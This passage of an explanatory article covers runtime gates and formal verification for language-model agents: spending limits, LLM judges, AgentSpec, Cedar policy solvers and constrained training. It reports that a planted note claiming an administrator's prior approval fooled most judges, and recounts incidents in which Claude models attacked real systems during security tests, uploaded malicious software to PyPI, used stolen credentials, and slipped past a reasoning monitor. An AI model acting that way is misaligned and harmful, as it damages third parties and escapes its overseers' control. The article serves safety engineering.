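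Ligatti and colleagues' stronger enforcer could hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived, but Ray's gate has to decide at once. Engineers can often avoid the problem by requiring the confirmation before the payment, which gives the safety property "no payment without approval".

### A spending limit, call by call

Suppose the assistant may transfer at most 500 dollars a day to each recipient. The gate keeps a daily total for each recipient and allows a transfer if that total plus the new amount is at most 500 dollars.

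| Day | Proposed call | Already sent to this recipient | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | transfer(Bob, 300) | 0 | 300 | allow |
| Monday | transfer(Carol, 400) | 0 | 400 | allow |
| Monday | transfer(Bob, 250) | 300 | 550 | block |
| Monday | transfer(Bob, 200) | 300 | 500 | allow |
| Tuesday | transfer(Bob, 250) | 0 | 250 | allow |

The blocked call has no effect, so Bob's counter stays at 300 and the later transfer of 200 dollars is still possible. The date must come from a trusted clock, because an agent that supplied the date itself could start a new day whenever it reached the limit. The rule lets the agent send 500 dollars to each of 20 people. If the owner wants to limit the total, the gate needs another counter.

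Engineers also want to check rules for mistakes before using them, such as a rule that can never block anything. Ray proves that no algorithm can do this for every rule if rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. An algorithm does exist for rules whose counters only go up and are compared only with fixed limits. These include the spending limit and the rule about withdrawn access.

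### Rules that depend on meaning

The rule about personal data is harder to enforce because the gate has to interpret the email. It usually relies on another language model as a judge, and the judge makes mistakes. Ray therefore uses conformal calibration to choose a threshold that keeps the probability of missing a violation below a set limit.

In a test of 23 judges on 97 ordinary and 35 malicious instructions, the gate blocked everything at a 5 per cent limit, whichever judge it used. This happened because a 5 per cent limit needs at least 19 malicious instructions for calibration, and each calibration used only 17 or 18, about half of the total. At a 10 per cent limit, the gate with Gemma-2-9B as judge missed only 1 per cent of the malicious instructions but wrongly blocked 78 per cent of the ordinary ones.

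Calibration on ordinary data also gives little protection against an attacker. Ray added a short note about an administrator's prior approval to the text the judges read. At a fixed threshold, the note raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

Ray also tested gates on a running agent, with 949 runs for each setting. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. A strict gate reduced this to 4, but it blocked 78 per cent of calls, and the agent completed 18 per cent of its tasks instead of 25. A more lenient gate blocked 12 per cent of calls and let 30 attacks succeed, a reduction that could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 paired runs, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate. Blocking a call changes what the agent tries next, so tests on recorded runs cannot fully predict how a gate will perform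 on a running agent.

### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language in which users write such rules themselves. A rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. Their example concerns bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger  Transfer
check    !is_to_family_member
enforce  user_inspection
end
```

If the recipient is not a verified family member, the agent pauses and asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action or make the language model reconsider. The last option gives no guarantee, because the model chooses the new action.

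Wang and colleagues tested the rules on three kinds of agent. The first was a programming agent that received 750 risky instructions and tried to run 422 programs in response. According to the published counts, the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79 per cent. They flagged nothing in two categories, but inspection showed that those programs did not contain the intended fault. The figure is 91 per cent without these categories, which fits the "over 90 per cent" that Wang and colleagues report. They judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless.

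The second was a household robot. Without the rules, it carried out up to 79 per cent of the hazardous tasks in a category. The rules reduced this to zero in all ten categories, but also lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. The third was a driving system, which obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios built around traffic violations. The rules added only milliseconds of computing time.

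Wang and colleagues wrote the code rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results are little evidence of how well the rules would catch dangers that nobody has foreseen. When OpenAI's model o1 wrote the rules, they caught 87 per cent of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios, but found only 71 per cent of the hazards for the robot. AgentSpec also doesn't prove that a condition matches what its author intended. For example, a check that searches a program for the delete command `rm` would miss a program that deletes files in another way.

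Later systems use more of the methods developed for shields. *MENTOR* (2026) tracks the order of calls in a game graph and checks their arguments with a solver, but its guarantee depends on a language model correctly translating the task and some tool results into a form the shield can use. *NOMOS* (2026) accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent cannot obtain a refund just by asserting that the customer qualifies. *Soteria* (2026) verifies the agent's whole plan before executing any of it.

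### Proving facts about a permission policy

Even if a gate works perfectly, the policy it enforces may contain mistakes. Solvers can find some of them before deployment. A solver searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, or proves that none exist.

AWS uses this method for agent permissions written in Cedar, its policy language. In one of its examples, a policy allows refunds if the customer's tier is both "gold" and "platinum". The solver proves that no request can satisfy both conditions, so the policy's author probably meant "or". The solver can also find policies that allow everything and pairs of policies that conflict.

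Solvers are especially useful when a policy changes. Suppose an agent may give a discount on orders of at least 50 units, except for limited editions. Someone changes the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. The policy now contains an extra condition and may look stricter. To compare the two versions, the solver looks for a request that only the new one allows:

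```
quantity ≥ 50  and  limited edition  and  quantity ≤ 200
```

An order for 73 limited-edition items satisfies this formula, so the new policy is more permissive. If no request satisfied it, the solver would prove that the change had not widened the agent's permissions.

The analysis is manageable partly because Cedar has no loops and stores no information between requests. Without stored information, a Cedar policy cannot keep a running total for the spending limit, so other software would have to supply it. AWS announced the service's general release in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). NVIDIA's *OpenShell* includes a similar prover, which either shows that an agent's modelled permissions stay within a set boundary or identifies an action that exceeds it.

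Permissions that an agent can use up need a different analysis. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, consider an agent with a list of two permissions. The first lets it delete file B once, and the second lets it delete file A once. For each call, the software uses the first permission on the list that fits.

If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up. The agent can then no longer delete B, which is a legitimate task, but it can delete A a second time, which is forbidden.

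Agenra checks whether a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one did. In a test of 51 revisions, it approved all 21 that met this condition and none of the 30 that did not. An approved revision can still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two preserves every old sequence but also permits a second email. The developers used Lean, a proof checker, to prove properties of the enforcement program, but the proofs assume that calls arrive one at a time and that the code passing them to the enforcement program is correct.

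### Formal constraints on training

There is much less formal work on how language models learn. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) describes a common approach, which maximises a learned score for helpfulness while keeping a learned measure of harm below a limit. This is a constrained MDP, so the limit applies to average harm and may improve safety only on average. Banerjee (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, notes that the usual way of adjusting the penalty for exceeding the limit has no provable safety guarantee. Banerjee uses a fixed penalty instead, but another trained model still determines what counts as harmful.

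*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a method that trains a model under a stricter limit on harm than the actual one, then tests whether an upper confidence bound on the harm stays within the actual limit. The paper applies the method to three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The bound again concerns a learned measure of harm, so it does not rule out a particular harmful answer.

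The method closest to a proof constrains the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute a region of parameter values in which every model meets a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. If an update leaves the region, the method moves the parameters back into it. For example, if the region allows a parameter to lie between 0.4 and 0.7 and training proposes 0.9, the method sets it to 0.7. This resembles the projection of unsafe actions, but it constrains the model's parameters instead of its individual actions.

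The guarantee does not depend on the new training data or the learning algorithm. However, the requirement is about average performance, which engineers must estimate from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with a certain probability. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as classifying images, detecting hate speech and adapting a model to several languages, but not on agents that use tools.

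In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) test a model after an update. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update should affect, such as medical questions. The test puts an upper bound on the share of decisions that changed on all other inputs. After ordinary updates, only about 7 to 36 per cent of the changed decisions fell inside the declared area. When training also kept the model close to its old decisions on other prompts, the test could certify for several kinds of update that at most 5 per cent of decisions outside the area had changed. Certification required between a few hundred and a few thousand unlabelled inputs.

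This certificate is also a statistical bound, and it does not show whether the changes are good. It worked mainly on multiple-choice questions. In open-ended chat, processing requests in different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of the unchanged model's answers, and no update passed the test.

Runtime monitoring therefore carries over to language-model agents much better than safe learning does. Companies already sell gates that can enforce exact rules on any model's tool calls at run time. In training, the strongest of these results are statistical, and none proves that a language model will itself obey "no payment without approval" for every input. Such a proof would have to cover every text the model could receive, whereas a gate only has to compare a few arguments with a rule.

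### A failed assumption about the environment

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had to find a secret piece of information on a target machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

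In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

The test design assumed that the model's actions could not reach a real system. A safety proof based on that assumption would no longer have applied, but the assumption was much easier to check than a model of traffic. Before each test, a program could have tried to reach an outside address, and a firewall could have blocked all connections except those to the exercise machines. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

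The models' behaviour also contributed. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. A firewall would not have had this weakness, because it checks addresses without interpreting the model's reasoning. Anthropic still considers secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers, and wants its models to behave well when other layers fail.

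### How much do narrow guarantees achieve?

Critics can argue that formal methods miss most of what matters in language-model agents, because an agent can deceive a customer or give dangerous advice without making a forbidden tool call. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) notes that a certificate covers only the properties in its specification, under the stated assumptions. If the specification only forbids actions, an agent that refuses every task satisfies it. Gopinath therefore proposes specifying what a system must be able to do as well as what it may do.

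An agent can satisfy even a simple approval rule without achieving the rule's purpose. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an agent that checks a passport application and records that it is ready. The user then edits a required field, but the old result stays in the agent's context. Similarly, a payment gate that only checks whether an approval exists might accept one for a different amount. Agenra can avoid this by tying each approval to the exact call and letting the agent use it only once.

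The best reply is that some actions are critical enough to justify a narrow guarantee. A large payment or the deletion of a database may be impossible to reverse, and a gate can block such a call even if an attacker controls the model's reasoning. Engineers can build the gate without defining good behaviour in general. AWS describes the permitted calls as a safety envelope within which the agent can act freely.

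This reply is convincing when every route to the critical action passes through the gate. A limit on a payment tool achieves little if the agent can also open a bank's website in a browser or write a program that makes the transfer. Engineers therefore have to restrict the agent's general tools too, for instance by blocking network access to banks and keeping payment credentials out of its reach. The gate can then guarantee that no payment goes through without approval, but the agent's explanation may still mislead the person who approves it.
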